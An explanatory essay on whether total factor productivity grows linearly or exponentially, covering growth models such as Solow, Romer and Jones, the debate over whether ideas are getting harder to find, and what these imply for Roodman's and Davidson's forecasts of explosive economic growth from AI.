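# Additive and Multiplicative Productivity Growth, and What Linear Growth Means for Forecasts of Explosive Growth from AI

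## What total factor productivity is, and how steps differ from rates

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of an economy's output that its measured capital and labour do not account for. If the same machines and the same hours of work produce more goods than they did ten years ago, TFP has risen. Economists use it as a rough measure of technology, and theories of growth rely heavily on it. In the standard model, a country that keeps adding machines while its TFP stays constant eventually stops getting richer per person.

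Since the 1950s, nearly every such model has assumed that TFP rises by a steady percentage each year, so that it compounds like money in a savings account. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argued that TFP instead rises by a steady amount each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) defends this claim with Bayesian statistics. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart over ten years, but over a century, from the same start, steady percentage growth gives more than three times as much TFP.

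The dispute also matters to the debate over AI and economic growth. Some forecasters think that advanced AI could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to 30% or more. In most of their models, new ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas. But new ideas may only add to productivity, not multiply it. Whether the case for such growth would still hold then depends largely on which quantity grows linearly.

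### Productivity as a residual

The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the services of capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is TFP. The exponent α is the capital share, and 1% more capital yields about α% more output. Philippon's main data source uses α = 0.3. At that value, doubling capital alone raises output by 23%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. Doubling A also doubles output, with no extra inputs.

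Nobody observes A. Statisticians observe output, capital and labour, and work out A from what remains:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1−α) × growth of L

Robert Solow derived this formula in 1957. If markets are competitive and each input earns what it adds to output, the weight on capital, α, equals capital's share of national income. Hulten's history of the idea, *Total Factor Productivity* (2001), gives official figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996. Output grew by 3.4% a year, capital services by 3.7% and labour input by 1.4%. With α at 0.3, capital and labour account for 2.1 points of output growth, which leaves 1.3 for TFP. The official TFP figure, which uses actual income shares as weights, was 1.2.

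A is a remainder, so it includes whatever the other terms miss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its handbook *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses alongside new technology. Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956, and Hulten points out that it mixes things we want to measure, such as the effect of innovation, with measurement error. A factory can therefore raise A by reorganising its shifts, without inventing anything.

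Measured TFP growth depends on how researchers treat education. If they count only hours of work, the effect of better schooling stays in A. If they weight the hours by skill, that effect moves into L, and A grows more slowly. The main data in the dispute differ on this point. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, whose series cover 23 countries from 1890, count raw hours for the whole economy. John Fernald's series covers only American business and adjusts labour for education. It also corrects for idle capacity, because machines left unused in a recession would otherwise show up as a loss of technology. To make the two comparable, Philippon puts education back into Fernald's TFP, following Solow, who counted any shift in the production function as technical change. This convention is defensible, but it makes the TFP trend depend partly on schooling, which may not keep improving as it did in the twentieth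 century. Philippon concedes that growth could then fall short of the trend.

Errors in price statistics can also distort the apparent shape of TFP growth. Real output is spending divided by a price index, so an index that misses improvements in quality understates output. In 1996 an American advisory commission estimated that missed quality improvements overstated consumer price inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that measured TFP growth has been too low by the same amount every year since 1947. A series that looks like a straight line in the statistics would then actually curve upwards, and its growth rate would approach 0.6% instead of zero. But the error probably has not been constant for very long. Hulten calculated that carrying it back to 1774 would cut American income per person in that year from $765 to $202, in 1992 dollars, and he doubted that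 income could have been so low.

### Constant steps and constant percentages

In the additive model TFP rises by a fixed step b each year:

A(t) = A(0) + b t

In the multiplicative model it rises by a fixed percentage g:

A(t) = A(0) (1 + g)^t

In the multiplicative model, next year's gain in TFP is proportional to its current level, whereas in the additive model the gain does not depend on that level.

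If TFP is 1 in 1947 and the annual step b is 0.0245, Philippon's estimate for the United States, then the additive model adds 2.45% of the 1947 level each year, however high TFP has climbed. The multiplicative model adds 2.45% of the current level each year.

| Years after 1947 | Additive: level | Additive: growth rate | Multiplicative: level | Multiplicative: yearly step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.45% | 1.00 | 0.025 |
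| 40 | 1.98 | 1.24% | 2.63 | 0.065 |
| 73 | 2.79 | 0.88% | 5.85 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 0.71% | 11.25 | 0.276 |

Under additive growth, the percentage growth rate is b divided by A, so it halves whenever the level doubles. The gain is the same every year, but the rate falls from 2.45% to under 1% by 2020, which can look like a slump. The first doubling takes 41 years, the next 82 and the one after that 163. At a constant 2.45%, every doubling takes a little under 29 years.

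This comparison is somewhat unfair to the multiplicative model, since nobody who had seen the data up to 2020 would choose 2.45%. A rate of about 1.4% also takes TFP from 1 to 2.79 in 73 years, but it adds less each year at first and more later. After 36 years it has reached 1.66, while the straight line is at 1.88. The models differ in curvature, which becomes clear only over a long period.

Jones and colleagues roughly calculate how long it takes to tell exponential growth from linear growth. They assume a trend of 2% a year and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the starting level. If g is the initial growth rate, the gap between the two curves after t years, as a fraction of the starting level, is e^(gt) − 1 − gt, which is close to (gt)²/2 while gt is small. The gap reaches two standard deviations when gt is about 0.2, which takes ten years at 2% a year. This calculation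 assumes the trend is known in advance, but with real data the forecaster has to estimate it, and it can change over time.

A step also can't be interpreted without its base year, the year in which TFP is set to 1. The American step of 0.0245 becomes about 0.07 if the base year is 1890 instead of 1947, because TFP nearly tripled between those years. Percentage growth rates don't depend on the base year, which is one reason people like them.

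Researchers let b or g drift slowly or jump occasionally. This blurs the contrast between the two models, because a multiplicative model whose g falls a little every year can trace a straight line as well as the additive model can. Philippon answers that an exponential benchmark is useless if it constantly has to be revised downward. That seems right for forecasting, but it doesn't explain why the rate falls.

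### Technology that multiplies everything, and technology that multiplies workers

In the production function above, A multiplies the joint product of capital and labour. Economists call such technology Hicks-neutral. They also use a labour-augmenting, or Harrod-neutral, form, in which technology acts like extra workers:

Y = K^α (Z L)^(1−α)

If Z doubles, each worker counts as two. Groth (2013) warns in *Balanced growth theorems* that the name does not indicate where the progress came from, and a better machine can show up as a higher Z.

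With a Cobb-Douglas function A and Z describe the same technology in different units. Matching the two formulas gives A = Z^(1−α), and therefore

Z = A^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0.3 the power is about 1.43. If technology grows by a constant percentage, the conversion changes only the percentage, so 2.45% a year for A becomes about 3.5% for Z, and both curves stay exponential. But if one measure grows linearly, the other does not. When A follows the additive column of the table, Z climbs from 1 to 2.65 in 40 years and to 5.87 in a century, and its yearly step grows from 0.035 to 0.060. If Z instead grows linearly, with steps of 0.035, A's yearly steps shrink and it reaches only 2.87 after a century instead of 3.45. The claim that technology grows linearly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, which in Philippon's case is A.

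It matters because income per person follows Z in the long run. On a balanced growth path, output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate, possibly zero, and the ratio of capital to output stays the same. Capital is output that people saved instead of consuming, so it inherits the trend in output, but hours of work do not. Any trend in output per hour along this path must therefore come from labour-augmenting technology. In *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) prove Hirofumi Uzawa's 1961 result that steady growth in output per worker is possible only if the technology can be written in labour-augmenting form. Output per worker then grows at the same rate as Z. Cobb-Douglas technology can always be written in this form.

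Under the additive model, the growth rate of Z keeps falling, so the economy never reaches a balanced growth path. It approaches one on which the growth rate of income per person is zero, although income per person rises without limit. Both are possible because a rising quantity can have a growth rate that shrinks towards zero, as the table shows for TFP.

### From straight lines to infinity

Linear and exponential growth are two points on a longer scale. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, works with an equation that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied to world population in 1960:

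dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the thing that grows and s is a positive constant. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s y^B, so B determines how the growth rate changes with size. Growth is linear at B = −1, where the yearly step is constant, and exponential at B = 0, where the growth rate is constant. Between those values, the growth rate falls as y grows, but the yearly steps get larger. Z behaves this way when A grows linearly, with B = −0.7. When B is positive, the growth rate rises as y grows. This is super-exponential growth, and in this equation y reaches infinity at a finite date.

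Suppose y starts at 1, with s = 0.0245 and B = 1, so that it initially grows at 2.45% a year. The first doubling takes 20.4 years. The growth rate doubles along with y, so the second doubling takes 10.2 years, the third 5.1, and so on. These times add up to 40.8 years, so y becomes infinite in the time it takes to double once in the additive model. No real economy can do this, and Roodman suggests reading such a result as directional, meaning that output may rise enormously or the system may break down.

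Super-exponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. In a model that Ronald Lee published in 1988, population and technology can follow double exponentials, which are curves whose logarithm grows exponentially. Their growth rates can rise forever, but population and technology remain finite at every date.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as annual growth above 30% in gross world product, the output of the whole world. At 3% a year the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three. The definition depends on the growth rate, not the shape of the curve, so a plain exponential would count as explosive if its rate were high enough, while a super-exponential curve can stay far below the threshold for thousands of years. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) still uses the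 30% figure, contrasting it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

The pattern of historical growth depends on the period and the measure. World output grew super-exponentially over the last 10,000 years, while output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. If Philippon is right, American TFP has meanwhile risen linearly. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a Roots of Progress comment on Philippon's paper, calls it the big puzzle of growth theory that growth looks faster than exponential over the very long term but slower than exponential in recent decades.

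If hours of work stay fixed and capital keeps pace with output, explosive growth of 30% a year from AI would require TFP to grow by about 20% a year. From a level of 2.79, that means a gain of 0.56 in a single year, about 23 times the post-war step, and the following year's gain would have to be larger still. TFP cannot grow this fast in steps of the present size, though the size of the step could jump. Output could also grow explosively through L, the labour term, while TFP kept growing linearly, if AI systems can do people's work and factories can build more of them every year.

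## 1956 to 2021: why growth theory assumed exponential technology

Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 explains how an economy accumulates capital, but it takes technology as given. Each year people invest a share s of output, while a share δ of the existing capital wears out:

dK/dt = s Y − δ K

Suppose that technology and the number of workers do not change. Every extra machine then adds less output than the one before it, and so pays for less new investment, but it wears out just as fast. Wear eventually catches up with investment, and output per worker stops rising. A country that saves more gets richer before this happens, but it happens all the same. Growth without end has to come from technology, and Charles Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, stresses that in Solow's model technology improves for reasons outside the model. (This is not the Jones of *Is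 Growth Additive?*)

Balanced growth also requires technology to improve at a constant percentage rate. Suppose people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, the labour force grows by 1% a year and labour-augmenting technology Z grows by 2%. On a balanced path, output and capital both grow by 3% a year. Investment must therefore equal 8% of the capital stock, 5% to replace what wears out and 3% for growth. Investing 20% of output achieves this when capital equals 2.5 years of output, and the economy moves towards that ratio from either side. The ratio would gradually rise to 3.3 if the growth of Z faded to zero, and would keep falling if Z's growth rate kept rising.

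Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, trace the appeal of exponential growth to its simplicity and to Nicholas Kaldor's "stylized facts", regularities that include a roughly constant ratio of capital to output. But this ratio is a weak test of whether growth is exponential, because a drift from 2.5 to 3.3 over a century or more would be hard to see in historical capital statistics.

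### What the early data could show

In 1957 Solow calculated American TFP for 1909 to 1949. Its yearly percentage change fluctuated around a roughly constant mean, as the multiplicative model requires. He also saw a possible break around 1930. TFP rose by an average of about 0.9% a year before it and about 2.25% after it.

Forty years of such data would hardly have been enough to distinguish exponential from linear growth. At 1.5% a year, an exponential rises from 1 to 1.81 in that time, and a straight line between the same end points is never more than 0.06 above it. The break makes the two even harder to distinguish, because a straight line followed by a steeper one looks like an upward curve. Philippon accordingly finds that his test has less power to reject the exponential model on Solow's original data than on the full series.

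Income per person, for which longer records exist, seemed to support exponential growth more strongly. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant-percentage trend to American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. That forecast would have been about 5% too high, since income grew by 1.81% a year before 1929 and by 1.75% after. A linear forecast that added the 1929 increase again every year would have been about a quarter too low.

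So American income per person did not follow one straight line over that century, and anyone who thinks technology grows linearly has to explain why it did not. Philippon can point to the break around 1930 and to capital, which makes income follow a curve even when A follows a straight line. Jones's numbers are also less precise than the forecast suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, which includes a doubling of the growth rate. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) describes the constant trend as only an approximation, since growth averaged 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970.

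### Ideas in proportion to ideas

Around 1990 economists began to build models in which firms and researchers produce the technology themselves. Paul Romer's model of 1990 has researchers who design new kinds of capital goods. A is the number of designs, and R is research effort. Any number of people can use a design at once, so Romer assumed that each researcher draws on all existing designs and produces new ones in proportion to them:

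dA/dt = c R A

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c R. A constant number of researchers therefore produces exponential growth, because each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to A.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reached the same result in 1992 with a model in which innovations improve existing products instead of adding new ones. Each innovation multiplies the quality of the best existing version of a product by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.2 and an innovation arrives every ten years, productivity grows by about 1.8% a year, however advanced the product already is. If they had assumed that each innovation adds a fixed amount of quality, the same flow of innovations would have produced linear growth. In both models, exponential growth follows from an assumption about the size of new ideas.

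The assumption can be tested. If the growth rate is c R, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a permanent research subsidy raises growth permanently. Jones objected that the number of scientists and engineers had risen exponentially in the rich countries while growth rates had stayed flat or fallen. Supporters of the models could answer that other changes had offset the extra research, but Jones thought it would take an astonishing coincidence for the effects to cancel out so neatly.

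### Jones's idea production function

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model. Its equation for new technology, the idea production function, is

dA/dt = c R^λ A^φ

The research exponent λ is below 1 when teams duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas. The spillover exponent φ is positive when old discoveries help with new ones, as a microscope helps a biologist. It is negative when researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones, which economists call "fishing out". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that earlier theories are special cases. Romer's has φ = 1 and λ = 1, while Solow's steady outside progress has φ = 1 and λ = 0, which means research makes no difference.

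Suppose research effort is constant, and write k for c R^λ. Then dA/dt = k A^φ, which is the equation Roodman used for world output, with φ = 1 + B. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating gives, for any φ other than 1,

A(t) = [A(0)^(1−φ) + (1−φ) k t]^(1/(1−φ))

For φ = 1 the solution is A(0) e^(kt). The table starts each path at A = 1 with growth of 2% a year.

| φ | A(t) | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
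|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 0.04t) | 1.73 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 0.40% |
| 0 | 1 + 0.02t | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.01t)² | 2.25 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 1.00% |
| 1 | e^(0.02t) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 2.00% |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.01t)² | 4.00 | infinite | – | – |

When φ = 0, existing ideas don't affect how quickly new ones are found, so technology grows linearly. When φ is between 0 and 1, technology grows as a power of time. When φ is above 1, technology becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Roodman's equation with a positive B.

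Exponential growth with constant research effort therefore needs φ to be exactly 1. At φ = 0.9, the 2% growth rate halves in 500 years, and at φ = 1.1, technology becomes infinite in 500 years. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, quotes Solow's remark about a similar model that the exponential case is an "extreme case, not something intermediate". A value close to 1 would still give nearly exponential growth for a long time, so this objection does not by itself rule out the model. But Groth's tentative impression is that this usually requires φ to be closer to 1 than the evidence warrants.

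Jones kept exponential growth by letting research effort grow. Suppose R grows at n a year. The growth rate of technology is

g = c R^λ A^(φ−1)

It can stay constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^(1−φ). The first grows at λn and the second at (1−φ)g, so

g = λn / (1−φ)

When φ is below 1, technology growth approaches this rate from any starting point. If A grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research effort and growth slows, while if A grows more slowly, research effort rises faster than the difficulty and growth speeds up. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because researchers produce the technology but their numbers must keep rising for a reason outside the model. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) describes the long-run rate as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort.

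Under this formula, technology can grow exponentially even when φ = 0. If λ = 1 and research effort grows by 1% a year, technology also grows by 1% a year in the long run. The table shows a straight line only because R is constant. We therefore can't conclude from a straight line in TFP that φ is 0 without knowing how research effort changed over the same period.

When A is TFP, income per person grows faster than A because capital accumulates as technology improves. Its growth rate is λn / [(1−α)(1−φ)], which is 1.43 times the growth rate of A at a capital share of 0.3. This factor is easy to miss, and Groth, Koch and Steger had to add it to their published formula in *Errata to When economic growth is less than exponential*.

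In Jones's model, n ultimately depends on population growth. Research effort can grow faster for a while if a larger share of people become researchers, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Groth adds that the relevant population includes every country that produces knowledge, so slower population growth in one country need not matter much. Cities and digital technology might also substitute for population growth for a long time, and in some newer models AI systems that do research take its place.

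### Growth that slows without stopping

If population eventually stops growing, Jones's formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero. Technology can still rise without limit while its growth rate approaches zero, as it does in the table for φ = −1, 0 and 0.5. Some economists nevertheless took a long-run growth rate of zero to mean stagnation. Alwyn Young wrote in 1998 that without strong enough spillovers development "grinds to a halt". Groth and colleagues showed in *Economic Theory* in 2010 that zero long-run growth does not imply stagnation.

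They put exponential and linear growth into one family by asking how quickly the growth rate itself declines. On what they call a regular growth path, its proportional decline is a fixed multiple D of the growth rate:

(dg/dt) / g = −D g

They call D the damping coefficient. It is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for linear growth. Above 1, the yearly increases shrink, and growth approaches stagnation as D goes to infinity. With constant research effort, Jones's equation gives D = 1 − φ.

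Assuming a constant research effort simplifies the mathematics, but it also assumes that society would keep paying for research on such a path. In one of their models, a planner divides a constant population between factories and laboratories. If the planner discounts future consumption at a constant positive rate and φ is below 1, everyone eventually works in the factories and technology stops improving, because the returns to research fall while the discount rate stays the same. If the planner gives future generations equal weight, research can continue forever. In a second model, technology improves through learning by doing, as a by-product of ordinary work, and growth continues even with discounting.

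Groth and colleagues also fitted their formula to income per person in OECD countries after the Second World War. The damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for Britain, which is close to exponential growth, to 1.43 for Germany, which means that yearly gains shrink. A coefficient of 1, which means linear growth, lies within this range. In the fitted formula, German growth falls from 12.4% in 1951 to about 1.3% fifty years later, while British growth falls only from 2.3% to 1.9%.

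They called the fit "remarkable" but did not claim that it beat a model in which countries slow down on the way to steady exponential growth. That alternative is quite plausible for Germany. Jones had found significant declines in post-war growth in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and attributed them to recovery from the war, since rebuilding a ruined factory brings a high return that fades once the rebuilding is over. A straight line in post-war German income may reflect this recovery, so it is weak evidence about new technology. The United States, where the war destroyed little, provides better evidence.

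### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Jones's equation allows φ to be anything, and measuring it requires data on research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, collected such data for the American economy, for individual technologies and for firms. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers:

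research productivity = (growth rate of A) / R

In Romer's model this ratio is constant. To measure R for the whole economy, they divided investment in research, software and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Almost all of the fall comes from the rise in research effort, since slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At this pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Under Romer's equation, with c unchanged, a 23-fold increase in researchers would have raised TFP growth from 1.5% a year to more than 30%.

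In the most famous example, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in most of their crop and medical series and in more than 85% of the firms they sampled.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, replied that these results depend on how large one takes an idea to be. A new design that needs 10% fewer components per transistor lets a chip hold 11% more transistors, whatever the starting number. Other ideas might add a fixed number. Growth in the number of transistors does not reveal which kind of idea produced it, yet the choice reverses the verdict:

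| Assumption about an idea | Change in yearly idea output, 1971–2014 | Change in researchers | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed percentage of transistors | none | 18 times as many | falls 18-fold |
| Adds a fixed number of transistors | 1,155,546 times as much | 18 times as many | rises 64,197-fold |

Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues measured progress inconsistently. They counted years of life saved for medicine because life expectancy rises in roughly equal steps, but used percentages for crop yields, which also rose in roughly equal steps. They also used percentages for TFP, although American TFP had grown linearly since 1950 in their own data. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, also dispute Bloom and colleagues' conclusion for American agriculture. They accept that research effort has risen much faster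 than the rate of productivity growth, but reject the inference that research has become less productive.

Bloom and colleagues had already partly conceded the point about definitions, calling their unit a convenient definition and writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, they added that linear growth strengthens their case because if research effort has to grow exponentially just to produce equal steps, exponential growth is certainly getting harder.

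For the economy as a whole, this reply seems right. At 1.5% a year, TFP nearly triples between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the same growth rate means an absolute increase almost three times as large. Measuring research productivity in absolute increases per researcher instead of percentages therefore makes its decline smaller, but it still falls about 14-fold because TFP grew far more slowly than research effort. The same change of unit reverses the result for transistors because their number grew by a factor of more than a million, far faster than the number of researchers.

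Guzey and colleagues have another objection that is harder to answer. They think TFP should never be used to measure innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, and few people would conclude that Italy had lost technology. If Guzey and colleagues are right, TFP figures provide little evidence about research, and a straight line might fit them well without describing how people discover things.

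Patents offer a measure of research output that does not depend on TFP. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes a 45-year panel of American firms in which patents per unit of research input rose and the link between patents and labour productivity stayed fairly steady. This counts against the view that researchers are running out of ideas. But the amount of invention per patent can vary, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can change patent counts even when research stays the same.

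### What the research data imply about φ

Bloom and colleagues also estimated how quickly research productivity falls as technology advances. If λ is 1, their estimate for the American economy corresponds to φ = −2.4, a strong fishing-out effect. For computer chips, φ is 0.8. Research productivity in chips falls quickly mainly because research effort has grown so fast. The underlying difficulty of research rises more slowly for chips than in the rest of the economy.

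Jones and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from the linear growth of TFP that φ is close to zero in the aggregate. The two estimates can be reconciled because, on a path of steady growth, the data determine only the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is about 0.29 in the aggregate figures. Both λ = 1 with φ = −2.4 and λ = 0.29 with φ = 0 give this ratio. The second pair implies no fishing out, but a great deal of duplication among researchers.

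If research effort keeps growing by 4.3% a year, both pairs give TFP growth of about 1.3% a year forever. If research effort stops growing, TFP grows linearly when φ is 0, which is the more optimistic forecast. Starting from 1.3% growth, TFP then rises to about 2.3 times its initial level in a century, compared with about 1.6 times when φ is −2.4.

Neither pair fits a strictly straight line in the past. With φ = 0 and λ = 0.29, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have made the yearly step about 2.5 times as large, with the increase spread over the whole period, but Philippon finds nearly constant steps since the war. He replies that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity and that prewar records are mostly missing, so research effort may have grown much less than 23-fold.

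Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tried to estimate the equation for several technologies and for TFP. Often, no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than setting λ = 0, which leaves research out of the equation. If φ = 0 as well, Jones's equation reduces to the additive model, with a constant step c. This describes the straight line but doesn't explain why so many more researchers have not made the steps larger.

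## 2020 and 2021: forecasts of explosive growth from AI

The productivity data behind these disputes cover little more than a century, but forecasters who take explosive growth seriously use data that go back much further. In the estimates of gross world product that Davidson uses, yearly growth passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE. It reached 0.3% in 1400 and 3% early in the twentieth century, so the first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades.

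A pattern like this is a poor guide to the future unless we know what caused it. The usual explanation is a loop in which people find ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In the forecasts, AI is a way to restart this loop.

### More people, more ideas

Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so world output grew mainly because the population did. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a growth model around this fact. In his model, an invention such as a better plough raises harvests, and the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. The larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent, so the next improvement comes sooner.

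Two things work against the loop. The amount of land is fixed, so twice as many farmers grow less than twice as much food, and new ideas may get harder to find. Write P for population, T for land and m for land's share of output:

Y = A P^(1−m) T^m

If income per person always returns to the same level, Y is proportional to P, which means that A is proportional to P^m. Now put P in place of research effort in Jones's idea production function. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

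P^(λ − m(1−φ))

Growth therefore speeds up as the population rises if λ/(1−φ) is greater than m. Davidson takes φ = −2.1 from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper and sets λ = 1, which makes the ratio 0.32. Kremer's high estimate of land's share, from sharecropping contracts, was one third. With those numbers growth would narrowly fail to speed up, but it would speed up if land's share were slightly smaller. However, Davidson's value of φ comes from twentieth-century research. In 2001, Charles Jones compared a similar model with 10,000 years of history and settled on φ = 0.5, which easily satisfies the condition unless λ is small.

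Kremer also tested the idea on five regions that were isolated from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 their ranking by technology matched their ranking by initial population exactly. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. Still, five is a small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

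### Roodman's date for infinity

Roodman (2020) wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He fitted the equation for super-exponential growth to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks with lasting effects, so that a lucky century leaves output permanently higher. He estimated B at 0.55, which means the growth rate rises by 46% whenever output doubles.

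The fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047. The median forecast for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. It is easy to see roughly where these dates come from. When the growth rate g equals s y^B, it changes over time according to

dg/dt = B g²

So 1/g falls by B every year and reaches zero after 1/(B g) years, at which point growth is infinite. Roodman's curve puts growth in 2020 at about 7%, which would make growth infinite in 26 years. But the world economy was growing at about 3%. Starting from 3% with the same B, it would take 61 years, more than twice as long.

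Davidson built a variant that starts from actual growth. It divides history into periods in which output rose by 60%, records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and draws future changes at random from that list, giving recent ones more weight. In this variant, the median date for explosive growth moves to 2093, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2036 and about a 15% chance that it never comes.

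Davidson also refitted Roodman's model to parts of the record:

| Data used | Median year in which growth first exceeds 30% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2043 |
| From 1000 CE | 2091 |
| From 1600 | 2171 |
| From 1800 | 2213 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1600 | 2951 |

The model fits the series from 1600 and 1800 poorly, so the dates it gives for them are very rough. Even so, it gives a date in this century only when one curve covers the centuries both before and after the industrial revolution.

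Estimates of world output before 1500 are also highly unreliable, but Roodman's median date moved by less than five years when he replaced the estimates with the highest or lowest values within their margins of error, because growth in ancient times was very low on any estimate. The shape of the curve is much less certain. Growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 and then risen once, over a few centuries, as Ben Garfinkel has proposed. Roodman's own results lend this some support, because his model's errors are like those we would expect from fitting a smooth curve to a step change in growth. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his model's predictions from earlier data, while output from 1990 onwards was below the 30th.

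A single step in the past would weaken the case for a particular date, but it would not rule out another step. Roodman concluded that the range of possible futures is wide and includes collapse. He says this view shapes Open Philanthropy's work.

### How the loop broke

A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out in a comment that Kremer's model fits the data only until a couple of centuries ago, when people at higher incomes stopped responding to economic gains by having more children. Economists call this change the demographic transition. Fertility in developed countries has fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have risen. Growth in output now makes people richer instead of increasing the population, and Kremer adjusted his model to account for this.

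In a fuller version of Roodman's model, output funds capital, labour and research. Given the returns to research measured by Bloom and colleagues, growth accelerates only if the exponents on the inputs that output can increase add up to more than 0.75. Davidson gives capital and labour a combined exponent of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for land, so the sum was well above the threshold while higher output still increased the population. When higher output no longer increases the population, the sum falls to capital's exponent, about 0.4, and growth stops accelerating.

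*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, also by Davidson, argues that the most plausible models need a growing population just to keep growth exponential, so they do not imply that the growth rate should have risen since 1880. The steady growth of the twentieth century is therefore compatible with the long-run loop.

Davidson considers it possible that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, but thinks the demographic transition mattered more. In the models, for any φ between −2 and 0.5, growth accelerates if output enlarges the workforce but not if the workforce grows independently of output. The models were built to explain the same history, so these results are not independent evidence, but they show that falling research productivity is compatible with explosive growth.

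AI could make the supply of labour grow with output again. If a company can build a machine that does any job more cheaply than a person, some of the economy's output can pay for more of these machines, which do the work of additional workers and researchers. In the calculation above, the sum of the exponents then returns to 0.9. Davidson thinks AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use, but would not have to replace people perfectly.

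### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson asked whether explosive growth would occur by 2100. The headline answer was a probability of more than 10%. An appendix gives a fuller forecast, for output per person:

| Growth of world output per person before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
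| Between 1.5% and 5% | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Davidson was confident only that explosive, steady and slowing growth should each get a probability above 10%, and wrote that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60% instead of 30%.

Davidson's report, the best-known forecast of explosive growth, treated falling growth rates as the most likely outcome a year before Philippon's paper. Davidson gives about 75% weight to theories like Jones's, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow, so economic growth should slow too without a breakthrough in AI.

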